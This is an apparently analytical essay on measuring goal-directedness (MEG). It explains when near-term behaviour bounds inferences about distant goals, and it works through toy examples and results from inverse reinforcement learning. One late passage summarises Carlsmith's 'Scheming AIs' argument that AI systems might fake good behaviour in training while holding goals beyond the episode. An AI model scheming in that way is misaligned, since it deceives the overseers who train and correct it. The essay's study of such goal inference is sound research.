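E_π[U_F] = Σ_n P_π(n) × Σ_f P(f | n) × U_F(f) = Σ_n P_π(n) × U_N(n) = E_π[U_N]

The policy affects how often each value of N occurs, but d-separation ensures that it does not affect P(f | n). Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_F as under U_N.

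So the same policies have an expected utility of, say, 0.62 under both functions, and the highest-entropy policies among them are also the same. Every model policy that comes from a goal about F therefore also comes from some goal about N. MEG uses whichever model policy predicts the agent best. Since the model policies for N include all those for F, the best one for N predicts the agent at least as well as the best one for F.

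### Next week and tomorrow

MacDermott and colleagues explain the theorem by saying that an agent that is goal-directed toward next week must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow. For example, a traveller who wants to be in Rome next week will or won't have a ticket, a passport and enough money tomorrow. Each combination gives her some chance of reaching Rome, and a utility function that ranks tomorrow's situations by that chance predicts today's choices just as well as her wish to be in Rome.

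The paper calls these pseudo-terminal goals. An agent that cares about F has a reason to control the variables between its decisions and F, but the values it wants them to take may depend on the circumstances. If the variables screen off F, the agent always wants them to take the same values, so it behaves as if it wanted those values for their own sake.

"Tomorrow" has to include everything near-term that affects the distant outcome. Suppose either the railway or the airline will be on strike, and the traveller always buys the ticket that will work. Her choices look random if the observer records only the kind of ticket, but they make sense once the observer also records which strike is coming.

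In a Markov decision process, a single state can serve as the near-term variables N. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse makes two moves, and the state after the second move separates both moves from the final reward. The state between the moves would not be enough, because the second move's effect on the reward does not pass through that state. The near-term variables therefore have to come after the last decision the observer is scoring.

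### What a low near-term score rules out

Suppose a mouse gets the cheese on 55% of mornings and errs equally often on both sides. Its score toward having the cheese is 0.005 nats per move. If having the cheese screens off the winter, no goal about the winter can score above 0.005. The observer can conclude this in October from the graph and the near-term score, without knowing that the cheese raises the chance of enough food from 0.3 to 0.7.

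The conclusion is about evidence in these moves. A clumsy mouse may care about January and still score 0.005.

The bound also requires the observer to consider every utility function over N. Suppose N is the size of the mouse's store, and a medium-sized store is best for the winter because a large one attracts thieves. An observer who considered only utility functions that increase with N could find a low score and wrongly rule out a winter goal.

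The algorithm for unknown utility functions has a similar problem. When it uses a neural network, it gives only a lower bound on the score toward N, but ruling out a distant goal requires an upper bound. A low result may mean only that the search missed the best utility function.

### Checking the graph

Hidden common causes are no problem when the observer can run policies and measure the outcome directly. But using N to bound the score toward F requires a causal graph, which the observer has to check.

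1. Draw the decisions, everything the agent saw or remembered when it made them, the near variables and the distant outcome. Add any common causes of these, including ones that nobody can measure.
2. Trace every path from each decision to F, following arrows in either direction. Include paths that leave the decision backwards, through something the agent saw.
3. Use the rules for chains, forks and colliders to see whether N blocks each path.
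4. If a path is open, add a chain or fork variable from that path to N. Then check every path again, because the new variable may be a collider on another one.

The graph has to include what the agent saw, because any open path from that observation to the distant outcome F is also an open path from the decision to F. Such a path exists, for example, when the side the cheese is on predicts where food will turn up in December.

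Everitt and colleagues treat a single-arrow path as always open, so no choice of N can block a direct arrow from D to F. Such an arrow usually means the observer has left something out, since a physical cause affects a distant outcome through intermediate events. The observer can replace D → F with D → X → F, where X is one of those events, and then record X.

Large graphs have too many paths to list, but a walking rule that Everitt and colleagues give for a related problem works here with small changes. The variables in N are marked, and the walk starts at F. It goes backwards along the arrows without passing through a marked variable, and can switch to going forwards at any point. When going forwards leads to a marked variable, the walk turns round and goes backwards again. If it can reach D, a path is open.

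One way to find a suitable N is to look for a complete cut through the graph. *The Telephone Theorem*, an essay about how information survives over long distances, gives the example of a box that someone closes and later opens. The inside can affect the outside only through the walls, or through the state of the box when it is closed and when it is opened. A full snapshot of the world at the end of the observation window is another cut, but nobody can record one, so the observer has to leave things out.

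### One open path

A small example shows what can go wrong if the observer leaves out the wrong variable. Its scores follow from MacDermott and colleagues' definition, though they do not discuss the example.

An agent sees a fair coin land and then turns a card to show heads or tails. Someone files a record of how the coin landed. A year later, a clerk compares the card with the record, and F occurs if they match. C is the coin, D is the agent's choice and N is the side that the card shows, so the graph is:

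C → D, D → N, N → F, C → F

The agent always copies the coin. A utility function over F that rewards a match predicts every choice, so the score toward F is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A utility function over N can only rank heads higher, tails higher or both equally. None of these predicts the choices better than chance, because the agent shows each side half the time, so the score toward N is 0. An observer who looked only at the card would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't have a goal about F.

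The theorem doesn't apply because the path D ← C → F is open. Adding the coin, C, to the near variables blocks that path. A utility function over both the card, N, and the coin can reward a match between them, so the score toward {N, C} is 0.69 and the bound holds again.

The same thing happens in the mouse example if the observer records the wrong variable. Suppose N is the square where the mouse ends up, rather than whether it has the cheese. A perfect cheese-seeker ends up on each side half the time, so it scores 0 toward its position and 0.69 toward the winter.

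Testing the data for conditional independence, instead of checking the graph, would not have revealed the problem. The card always shows the agent's choice, so D adds no information about F once N is known. But P(f | n) still depends on the policy. If the agent copies the coin, a card showing heads always matches the coin, whereas if the agent chooses at random, it matches half the time. The proof requires P(f | n) to be the same under every policy, which d-separation in the graph guarantees.

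### A very weak path has the same effect

Now suppose the clerk's comparison barely affects F, which occurs with probability 0.51 if the card matches the coin and 0.49 if it doesn't. The agent still copies the coin every time.

All the scores stay the same when the effect of a match on F falls from 100 percentage points to two. This change only divides the differences in expected utility by fifty, and multiplying a utility function by a constant leaves MEG unchanged. The best-fitting β is infinite in both cases. The score toward F stays at 0.69 for any effect above zero and drops to 0 only when the effect disappears. An open path too weak to measure can therefore make the bound wrong by the largest possible amount.

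Researchers who estimate effect sizes can use a short-term measure, called a surrogate, in place of a distant outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cancer studies that use tumour size in place of mortality. A related paper by the same group, *Estimating Treatment Effects using Multiple Surrogates*, states the usual condition that the treatment and the outcome must be independent given the surrogate. The group combines several short-term outcomes. The 2019 version of *The Surrogate Index* uses employment in the first six quarters after a Californian job-training programme to estimate effects that would otherwise have taken nine years to observe.

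If the programme also affected later employment by one percentage point in a way the early figures missed, the estimate would be wrong by roughly one point. The 2019 version works out the bias from violations of each key assumption. A small violation does not guarantee a small error in a MEG bound.

MacDermott and colleagues do not prove an approximate version of their theorem, but one follows from the softmax formula for a single decision. Suppose that some utility function over N gives the right expected utility of every choice in every situation to within δ. Switching from the exact values to the approximate ones changes the log-probability of any choice by at most 2βδ, taking β as positive. Therefore:

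score toward F at rationality β ≤ MEG_N(D) + 2βδ

In the weak version of the coin example, with utilities of 0 and 1 for F, a constant utility of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.01. If β is at most 10, no goal about F can score more than 0.2 nats above the score toward N. An agent would need a β of about 230 to copy the coin 99% of the time for a two-percentage-point difference. The observer can rule out distant goals that require such extreme sensitivity to small differences only with independent reason to think that the agent lacks it. An agent that computes the probabilities exactly might have that sensitivity.

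### Hidden common causes

In the coin example, the agent saw the variable that opened the path, but a path can also be open because of something the agent never sees.

Suppose a sender can write "yes" or "no", and a secret key determines whether the post office reverses the message. The recipient has the same key and undoes any reversal. D is what the sender writes, N is the message the post office delivers, H is the key and F is what the recipient reads after undoing any reversal. The key is equally likely to reverse the message or leave it alone, and the sender always writes "yes".

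The message in the post, N, says "yes" half the time whatever the sender writes, so the score toward N is 0. The recipient always reads "yes", so the score toward F, what the recipient reads, is 0.69. N is a collider on the path D → N ← H → F, where H is the key, so knowing N opens that path. Recording the key as well as the message blocks it.

Randomly assigning the sender's messages would not close this path, because the key would still affect both the posted message and what the recipient reads. Randomisation removes the arrows into D, so it can only close paths that begin with an arrow into D.

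In the mouse example, H might be a damp burrow that spoils both the newly collected cheese and the food stored earlier. Any cause that affects the near measurement and also affects F by another route creates the same kind of path. The observer can record either that cause or a variable on its other route to F.

### Partial measurement

A near variable can also miss part of what the agent does. Suppose a mouse can take either cheese or an equal weight of seeds, and always takes the seeds, which, unlike cheese, don't rot before January. If N is the weight of food in the store, the score toward N is 0, while the score toward the winter reserves is 0.69. The choice affects the winter reserves through the kind of food stored, not its weight.

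Recording an effect of the right variable, instead of the variable itself, doesn't block the path either. Everitt and colleagues describe a fitness app that estimates walking distance from a step count. Once you know the step count, the estimate adds no information about the user's physical activity. But if you know only the estimate, you can still learn more from the step count, because the estimate is noisy.

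The MEG bound can hold even when the measurement is noisy. Suppose a camera reports correctly 90% of the time whether the mouse has the cheese. The report does not d-separate the move from the winter, but it changes the expected utilities only by a constant and a scale factor, so the score toward the report equals the score toward the cheese. In general, the bound holds if some utility function over the readings has an expected value, for each true state, equal to the original utility of that state. D-separation is therefore sufficient for the bound but not always necessary. If a measurement gives the same readings for seeds and cheese, however, no utility function over those readings can distinguish them.

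### Memory and notes

An agent's memory at the end of the window is part of the state of the world, and leaving it out of the near-term variables can leave open a path to the distant outcome. Suppose a mouse buries a seed and can then either pause to look at a nearby stone or hurry away. The seed is in the ground either way, so a mouse that always pauses scores 0 toward the location of its food. But pausing helps it find the seed in January, so it scores 0.69 toward having enough food then. Pausing affects what the mouse remembers, which affects where it digs, which affects F.

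Written notes, trail markings and messages to other agents have the same effect. They can also preserve what the agent saw. If the agent in the coin example remembered the coin and later acted on that memory, a path would run from its choice back to the coin, forward to the memory and on to F. The observer can block that path by recording the memory at the end of the window, even without learning how the coin landed, as long as the coin has no other effect on F.

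### Decisions after the window

The mouse will make more decisions between October and January. The theorem allows this, but those decisions count as part of the environment. When computing the score, the observer uses the model policies to vary the decisions in D and keeps the mouse's later policy fixed.

The score toward F can therefore depend on what the mouse will do later. If it will abandon its burrow in December, the autumn cheese doesn't affect January and the score is 0. If it will stay and eat from its store, the same autumn moves can score 0.69. The score toward N is the same in both cases. The bound also holds in both cases, as long as the later decisions depend on the autumn ones only through N.

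The bound does not cover decisions made after the window. A mouse that wanders aimlessly throughout the window and starts hoarding the next day has a low near-term score, and the observer can conclude only that its earlier moves show little evidence of a winter goal. Adding the later decisions to D would not help, because near variables from October cannot block the paths from those decisions to the outcome in January.

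Another path can appear when the observer pools moves from many mice. Each mouse's temperament affects both its moves in the window and its decisions in December, so temperament is a common cause of D and F. Scoring each mouse separately removes this path if each mouse's temperament is stable, because temperament is then a constant.

### Too much detail

Adding a variable to N can never lower the score, because every utility function over the smaller set is also a utility function over the larger one. The same is true of measuring a variable more finely. Putting more detail into N can therefore only loosen the bound.

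At the extreme, N includes everything the agent saw and did. For any deterministic policy, a utility function can then assign 1 to the action the policy chooses in each situation and 0 to every other action. That policy is the only optimal one, so it gets the highest possible score. The score toward F can be no higher than this maximum, which the observer already knew.

MacDermott and colleagues state this problem in terms of an agent's actions, but recording the actions alone may not produce the top score if the agent reacts to what it sees. In the coin example, the card records the agent's action exactly, yet the agent scored 0. Once N also includes what the agent saw, the score for a single decision is log(number of options) minus the entropy of the policy, which measures only how predictable the agent is in each situation.

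The near variables that fixed the coin example have this problem. The coin and the card together reveal what the agent saw and what it did. An agent that ignores the coin and always shows heads has no tendency to bring about F, but it gets 0.69 toward {N, C}, the same as the agent that copies the coin.

M, which records whether the card matches the coin, is a better near variable. F depends on the card and the coin only through M, so M d-separates the choice from F. M also doesn't reveal which side the agent chose.

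| Agent | Card (N) | Card and coin (N, C) | Match (M) | Distant outcome (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the coin | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Copies the coin 80% of the time | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always shows heads | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The card alone gives an invalid bound for the first two agents. The card and coin together give a valid bound for all four, but that bound is useless for the agent that always shows heads. M gives the lowest possible valid bound in every row.

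M works because it keeps only the distinctions that affect F. A reader's comment on *The Telephone Theorem* suggests a general way to find such a variable. To predict one variable from another, it is enough to know the conditional distribution of the first given the second. Here, the observer can group all near states that give the same probabilities for F and record only the group. For the mouse, "has the cheese" is one such group, since it includes both getting the cheese on the left and getting it on the right.

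To group states correctly, however, the observer has to know which distinctions between them affect the probability of F. The theorem was appealing partly because the observer did not need to measure how N affects F. Choosing a coarse N requires some of that knowledge, though knowing which states are equivalent takes less information than knowing the probability of F in each.

Memory makes the trade-off harder. An agent that logs everything it sees and does still has a full record of its behaviour at the end of the window. If the log can affect F, the observer has to include all of it or show that only part of it matters. Including all of it gives every deterministic policy the top score.

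Adding a variable never lowers a set's score, so picking the highest-scoring set would not answer Rajcic and Søgaard's granularity objection. The observer has to choose the level of detail for another reason, such as which variables screen off the suspected distant outcome.

### Optimisation at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proved a similar result about a different quantity. He compares how likely each outcome is with the agent acting and how likely it would be under some reference behaviour, such as random choice. The difference between the two distributions, in bits, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

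KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

P is the distribution with the agent, and Q is the reference distribution. Wentworth calls this the number of bits of optimisation and shows that it cannot increase as effects pass from one layer of variables to the next.

The argument needs a screening condition like the one in the MEG theorem. If N affects F in the same way whether or not the agent is acting, then the joint distributions of N and F with and without the agent acting differ by exactly as much as the distributions of N alone. Looking only at F discards information, so the distributions of F can differ by no more than those of N.

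Both results limit a distant quantity by a near one, but the quantities behave very differently when effects are weak. Suppose that getting the cheese raises the chance of enough winter food only from 0.50 to 0.51. A perfect mouse always gets the cheese, and a random one gets it half the time. These figures follow from the two definitions:

| Measure | Toward the cheese (N) | Toward the winter (F) |
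|---|---|---|
| MEG | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| KL divergence from random choice | 1 bit | about 0.00007 bits |

The perfect mouse has enough food for the winter with probability 0.51, and the random mouse with probability 0.505. Those distributions are almost identical, so the perfect mouse has applied almost no optimisation to the winter outcome. But it chooses exactly as a mouse that cared only about winter food would, so MEG stays at its maximum.

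KL divergence measures how much the agent changed the outcome, while MEG measures how well a goal about the outcome explains the agent's choices. A person who votes for the same party in every election may be completely consistent in wanting it to win, yet have almost no effect on whether it does. An observer would use KL divergence to assess the agent's power and MEG to assess its aims.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay reviewing earlier proposals, calls for a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function. MEG has this property, but as a result it cannot distinguish an agent with a large effect on F from one with a tiny effect.

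KL divergence is also less sensitive to a weak open path. In the coin example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the agent applies 0 bits of optimisation to the card and about 0.0003 bits to F, which violates Wentworth's inequality only slightly. The MEG inequality fails by 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Weak effects are also hard to measure. To detect the difference between 0.50 and 0.51 with a standard statistical test, an observer would need about 39,000 winters with the cheese and as many without (at 5% significance and 80% power). With fewer, the observer could not reliably tell whether the cheese helped, hurt or made no difference, and if it made no difference, the score toward F would be 0. The near-term score does not require this measurement, but it relies on the graph, where an equally weak path can invalidate the bound and is just as hard to find.

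## Why a high near-term score does not establish a distant goal

The theorem allows an observer to infer a low distant score from a low near-term one. A high near-term score does not support a similar inference, because an agent can score high toward the near variables and low toward the distant outcome. Even a high score toward both would not show whether the agent cares about the distant outcome.

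### An agent with three options

Suppose a mouse can fill its store with hazelnuts (a), acorns (b) or berries (c). N is what the store holds when the window closes, and F is whether the food is still edible in January. Both kinds of nut keep until then but berries rot, so F is the same for a and b. The graph is D → N → F, so the theorem applies. The mouse always takes hazelnuts.

A utility function over N can assign 1 to hazelnuts and 0 to the other foods. Hazelnuts are then the only best choice, so a model mouse with infinite β takes them with certainty, and the score toward N is log 1 − log ⅓ = log 3, or 1.10 nats. The highest-scoring utility function over F favours edible food, which makes hazelnuts and acorns equally good. The model of MacDermott and colleagues divides probability evenly among actions that tie for best, so it gives hazelnuts a probability of ½, and the score toward F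 is log ½ − log ⅓ = log 1.5, or 0.41 nats.

The same calculation for other mice gives:

| Mouse | Score toward the food stored (N) | Score toward edible food in January (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes hazelnuts | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Takes hazelnuts or acorns, half the time each | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Always takes berries | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Takes any of the three at random | 0 | 0 |

For the hazelnut mouse, the gap of log 2, or 0.69 nats, comes entirely from its preference for hazelnuts over acorns. A goal about January does not explain that preference. The mouse may like the taste, or it may go to the nearest pile out of habit.

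The mouse may still have a winter goal despite the gap. A mouse that wants food in January and settles ties by taste would also take hazelnuts every time. Similarly, in CliffWorld, a policy that was optimal for a wide goal region scored higher toward a narrower one. So a gap shows that F is not the whole explanation, but F may still be part of it.

The distant score can also be 0, however high the near-term score is. If berries kept as well as nuts, F would be the same whatever the mouse took, so the hazelnut mouse would score 0 toward January while still scoring 1.10 toward its store.

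Equal scores would not show that F is the goal either. The berry mouse has the highest possible score toward both variables because its choices perfectly fit a wish to have nothing edible in January, though more probably it likes berries. In the cheese example, N and F each have two values, so the two scores are equal for every possible policy as long as the cheese makes any difference to the winter. This is true even for a mouse that does not know winter is coming. The equality comes from the link between cheese and winter, so it is not evidence about the mouse.

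### Replacing a distant goal with a near one

Two derivations by Wentworth show why a better score would not solve this problem. One comes from the discussion of his essay *The Pointers Problem*, which concerns people's preferences about things they do not observe. In the essay's opening example, an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The person would prefer the other world, but is likely to rank the two about equally because the difference is not visible in the pictures.

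Wentworth divides the variables into observations O, actions A and latent variables L, which the agent never sees. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value of some utility u(O, A, L). Now average out the latent variables:

u′(o, a) = E[u(o, a, L) | o, a]

Averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging all at once, so every action has the same expected utility under u′ as under u. An agent with utility u′, which depends only on what it sees and does, therefore makes the same choices as one that cares about the latent variables.

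For example, suppose a mouse will die before spring and is storing food for its young. It finds a hole, smells whether it is dry or damp, and either uses it or moves on. The young survive with probability 0.7 if the mouse uses a dry hole, 0.2 if it uses a damp one and 0.4 if it moves on. A second mouse, with no interest in its young, could value using a dry hole at 0.7, using a damp one at 0.2 and moving on at 0.4. Both mice would use the dry holes and leave the damp ones, making mistakes equally often at any given β.

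The theorem's proof uses the same step when it replaces a utility function over F with its average given N. Here the near variables are everything the agent sees and does, so Wentworth needs no separate set of variables to screen off the distant outcome. (He does need the agent's actions to depend only on its observations.)

Averaging can turn a distant goal into a near-term one, but not every near-term goal can be produced this way. For example, no goal about January averages out to a preference for hazelnuts over acorns. The theorem's inequality therefore has no converse, so a high near-term score does not establish a distant goal.

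### Building a near-term goal from any set of values

The other derivation appears in the comments on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an essay about agents that store the results of their planning. A value function V(x, t) gives the most utility the agent can still obtain from state x at time t. An agent that has stored these values doesn't need to plan again, because it can move to whichever reachable state has the highest value.

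One might hope that an observer who could read the stored numbers would learn whether the agent's goal was near or distant. But for any value function, Wentworth constructs a short-term utility function that produces it. If utility u depends on the state and the time, and chance plays no part, then

V(x, t) = u(x, t) + max over next states x′ of V(x′, t+1)

and rearranging gives

u(x, t) = V(x, t) − max over next states x′ of V(x′, t+1)

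At the last step nothing follows, so u equals V. Working backwards from there gives u at every earlier step. (The comment prints the equation with the opposite sign. It also lets u depend on the action, but a separate adjustment for each action would make all actions equally good, and V would no longer determine the choice.)

Suppose a mouse has a nut on Monday and buries it by Tuesday in either a shallow hole or a deep one. Its stored values are the chances of having enough food for the winter: 0.4 for the shallow hole, 0.7 for the deep one, and 0.7 for Monday, when it can still choose. The formula gives a utility of 0 for Monday, 0.4 for a shallow hole on Tuesday, and 0.7 for a deep one. A mouse that preferred deep holes and cared about nothing after Tuesday would have the same stored values and dig the same hole.

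The construction works even for values that no winter goal could produce. If the stored value for Monday were 0.9, the formula would add a utility of 0.2 for holding a nut on Monday. A goal that concerns only the final outcome rules out such additions, which makes a coherence test possible.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers environments with chance. Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In a given environment, with the policy and the discount factor fixed, each value function corresponds to exactly one reward function that depends only on the state. (The discount factor multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay.)

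Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for agents that make mistakes in the softmax way. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. There is then exactly one reward function for which π is the best policy and v is the value function:

f(s, d) = λ log π(d | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, d) × v(s′)

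Here γ is the discount factor and λ is 1/β, so a larger λ means a noisier agent. The observer can learn π by watching the agent for long enough, but this provides no information about v.

Setting v to zero everywhere leaves f = λ log π, a reward that explains each choice without reference to later states. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, with β = log 2, the formula gives −0.32 for going to the cheese and −2.32 for going away. These differ by 2, as do the example's original rewards of +1 and −1. If v instead gives high values to states with a full store, the reward changes and the behaviour stays the same, but the explanation now depends partly on later states.

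Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With 10 states and 2 actions, the reward function consists of 20 numbers. The policy gives 10 independent probabilities, one for each state, so 10 numbers remain undetermined, one for each state value. They note that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume a short-sighted agent, which amounts to setting v to a constant. An observer who applied such a method to the mouse would infer a near-term goal whatever the mouse wanted.

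This freedom is so large partly because the reward can depend on the action. Cao and colleagues also find conditions under which the observer can recover a reward that depends only on the state, so MacDermott and colleagues' advice to leave actions out of the utility function helps here too. The advice does not help with the cheese and winter goals, since neither refers to actions.

### Whether the difference is empty

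An agent that wants F acts the same as an agent that wants only N, and values N according to the F it leads to, as long as the link from N to F stays fixed and the first agent understands it. If that agent misunderstands the link, it acts on its mistaken belief. Suppose a mouse wants food in January and wrongly believes that cheese keeps and seeds rot. It always takes cheese, like a mouse that simply prefers cheese. An observer who scored it using the true link would conclude that it was consistently trying to have no food in January.

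A follower of Dennett may reply that if the winter goal and the cheese goal both predict every move, both ascriptions succeed, and no hidden fact makes one of them the true goal. The philosopher Donald Davidson took a similar view of language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he held that rival interpretations of a speaker will always exist and that no objective criterion can decide between them. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise hold that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

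But the two goals lead to the same moves only while the link stays the same. If cheese starts to rot before January and the mouse learns of it, the mouse should switch to seeds if it has the winter goal but not if it has the cheese goal. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic models. People's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a model that only fits their past decisions can fail after a change of policy. To predict behaviour in a new environment, the observer needs the actual reward function, not just one that reproduces the old behaviour.

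Dennett can accept this answer, since his standard is successful prediction and these predictions differ. His followers are right only about goals that would lead to the same behaviour under every possible change. For example, "wants cheese if cheese keeps, seeds if only seeds keep, and so on for every other case" is a longer description of the winter goal.

The difference also matters to anyone who acts on the ascribed goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. A healthy ice cream would change the link between food and health, and Alice would then switch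 to it only if she had been eating vegetables for her health.

Marklund and colleagues then prove that a common method of learning rewards gets such cases wrong. They assume that a person comparing two short sequences of events considers both the rewards along the way and the value of the state each sequence leads to. The method models the person as considering only the rewards. If it has unlimited comparisons between single steps that share a starting state, and these comparisons together connect all the states, the learned reward equals the person's value function plus a constant, so the method would treat Alice's vegetables as rewarding in themselves.

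They use an environment with three states to show how much harm this can do. An agent waits in a common state and, at each step, has a small chance ε of reaching an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to a goal state that gives a large reward M, after which it returns to waiting. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 999, or about 9.8 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever and receives −1 per step, the worst possible result. The intermediate state has a high value only because it leads to the goal, but the agent collects that value again at every step it stays there.

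In this example, the learned reward predicts the person's single-step choices perfectly, but an agent that maximizes the sum of that reward over many steps behaves quite differently from the person, even though the environment is unchanged. A near goal can therefore substitute for a distant one only if the observer also specifies how the agent plans, and in particular when the agent receives the reward for the near goal.

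Watching an agent in several environments can narrow down its rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets an experimenter choose a series of environments, each of which further constrains the reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can determine the reward function up to a constant. Both results assume that the agent acts optimally in a sense the observer already knows. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) and find that no number of environments is enough to determine the reward function. A mouse that keeps taking cheese even after the cheese has started to rot may like cheese, or it may want food for the winter and plan badly.

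### Whether simplicity can break the tie

If two goals fit the evidence equally well, an observer might prefer the simpler one. Dennett's position gives this preference some support. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on his work, the patterns that people call beliefs and desires predict behaviour unusually well for how simple they are.

Under Orseau and colleagues' prior, each extra bit of description halves a goal's weight. Data can normally make up for that, but here the two goals make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. The odds therefore depend entirely on the descriptions chosen for the goals. If the winter goal takes ten more bits to describe than the cheese goal, the odds against it are 1,024 to 1 before the first morning and still 1,024 to 1 after twenty thousand mornings.

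Sometimes the distant goal is simpler than any near goal that fits the behaviour equally well. For AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, the distant goal is to win. If an observer watches only the first fifty moves of a game, a near goal that fits them as well would have to rank the possible positions after move fifty by how likely each is to lead to a win. That ranking would be enormously long if written out without mentioning the result of the game. The distant goal is also simpler for Alice if she also goes running, sleeps early and avoids cigarettes. The goal of staying healthy explains all of these choices, whereas near goals would need a separate taste for each.

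A near goal explains a thermostat's behaviour more simply than a distant one. The goal "keep the temperature near the setting" predicts when the thermostat turns on the heating. The goal "keep the residents healthy into old age" predicts the same thing if we also assume that the set temperature is the healthiest one for them. The distant goal needs this extra assumption to match the near goal's predictions, and the assumption doesn't improve any of them.

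The Go example is less decisive than it looks, because a near goal can be defined in terms of the distant one. "Reach positions from which a win is likely under the present rules" is only a little longer than "win", provided that both descriptions can use the same model of the game. The extra length is only a few bits, so the odds against the near goal are modest. The two goals still differ, because if the rules changed, an agent with the near goal would keep aiming for positions from which a win was likely under the old rules.

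The shortest description of an agent's behaviour may also reveal more about the task than about the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study in which El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracked the animals' progress through a task. On Rajcic and Søgaard's reading, the mice could reach the goal without representing it explicitly. "Wants to reach the end" might be the simplest summary of a mouse's behaviour even if nothing in the mouse represents the end.

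Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general limit. They split an agent's policy into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into choices. They show that even with a reasonable preference for simplicity, an observer cannot tell the true split from others that would lead to very bad results if acted on. A mouse that always takes the cheese might like cheese and choose well, or dislike cheese and always choose what it likes least. The second explanation is barely longer than the first. They conclude that the observer needs further assumptions about what counts as rational or valuable, and that these cannot come from observation alone.

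Knowing how an agent came about can support another kind of assumption, about which goals it is likely to have. *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, considers goals that extend beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards the system. One argument in the report is that goals do not have time limits by default, so making a system indifferent to everything after a certain point takes extra work. On this view, "have food until the window closes" is the natural goal "have food" with a condition added. The report does not treat this as settled, because developers can also design training to punish goals that extend beyond the episode. An observer would therefore need to know how the agent was trained to favour the distant goal for this reason.

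## Checking whether choices in different situations fit one distant goal

A near goal can produce the same choices as any distant goal, but it can also produce patterns of choice that fit no goal about the final outcome. An observer can look for these patterns without fitting a utility function, by checking whether the agent's choices are coherent. Choices in different situations are coherent if they can all be optimal for one ranking of final outcomes, excluding the trivial ranking that rates all outcomes equally.

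### The equation behind every distant goal

Wentworth explains the idea in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* with a number game. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. Each turn offers four moves: add 2; subtract 1; double the number if it is a multiple of 5, otherwise leave it alone; or halve it if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. A move that would take the number outside 0 to 99 does nothing. Only the final number earns points, and any table can set how many points each number is worth.

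The value V of holding a number at some turn is the best final score the player can still reach from it. From 23 the four moves lead to 25, 22, 23 and 70, so

V(23, turn 5) = max{V(25, turn 6), V(22, turn 6), V(23, turn 6), V(70, turn 6)}

In general, the value of a state equals the highest value among the states reachable next:

V(s, t) = max over next states s′ of V(s′, t+1)

This is the Bellman equation with no reward along the way. The utility function enters only at the last step, where V equals U. At every earlier step the equation depends on the rules of the game and not on the goal, so it is the same for a player who wants a high number and a player who wants exactly 37. Suppose an observer could read a player's stored values and found a value of 80 for holding 23 at turn 5, but no value above 60 for the four numbers reachable from it. Those five values would rule out every goal about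 the final number.

### The cookie, the carrot and the pizza

Usually the observer sees only the choices. In Wentworth's example, an agent holds one of three foods at time 1 and can keep it or exchange it. It always exchanges a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If each choice reveals a strict preference, then at time 2

V(cookie) > V(pizza) > V(carrot) > V(cookie)

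which is impossible.

The conclusion depends on what the agent does when two options are equally good. If it picks at random, then always making the same choice reveals a strict preference, and no ranking of the foods fits its choices. If it can break ties in any way, each choice shows only that the chosen food is at least as good as the other, and all three foods must have the same value. MEG gives a matching result too. If the agent starts with each food equally often, its score for the food it ends up with is 0, because any utility function that predicts one exchange better predicts another worse.

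A cycle of three choices is inconsistent only if all three concern the same moment. An animal that exchanges a cookie for a carrot on Monday, the carrot for a pizza on Tuesday and the pizza for a cookie on Wednesday has not contradicted itself. If it wanted a cookie on Wednesday night, every exchange was optimal, since each left a cookie within reach. The observer therefore needs to repeat the test with the same deadline and different starting points.

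### The toy coherence theorem

Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, extend the argument to any number of steps. In their setting, the current state and the agent's move determine the next state. The agent sees the whole state, and utility depends only on the state at the final time T. They prove that some policies are optimal only for a constant utility function over final states. These are exactly the policies whose contradictory choices link all the final states together.

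For the proof, suppose a policy is optimal for some U. At some step the agent could go to either A or B from each of two states, and it goes to A from one and to B from the other. The first choice requires V(A) ≥ V(B) and the second requires V(B) ≥ V(A), so the two values are equal. Now follow the policy from A to the final state it reaches, f(A), and from B to f(B). Because the policy is optimal, U(f(A)) = V(A) and U(f(B)) = V(B), and therefore

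U(f(A)) = U(f(B))

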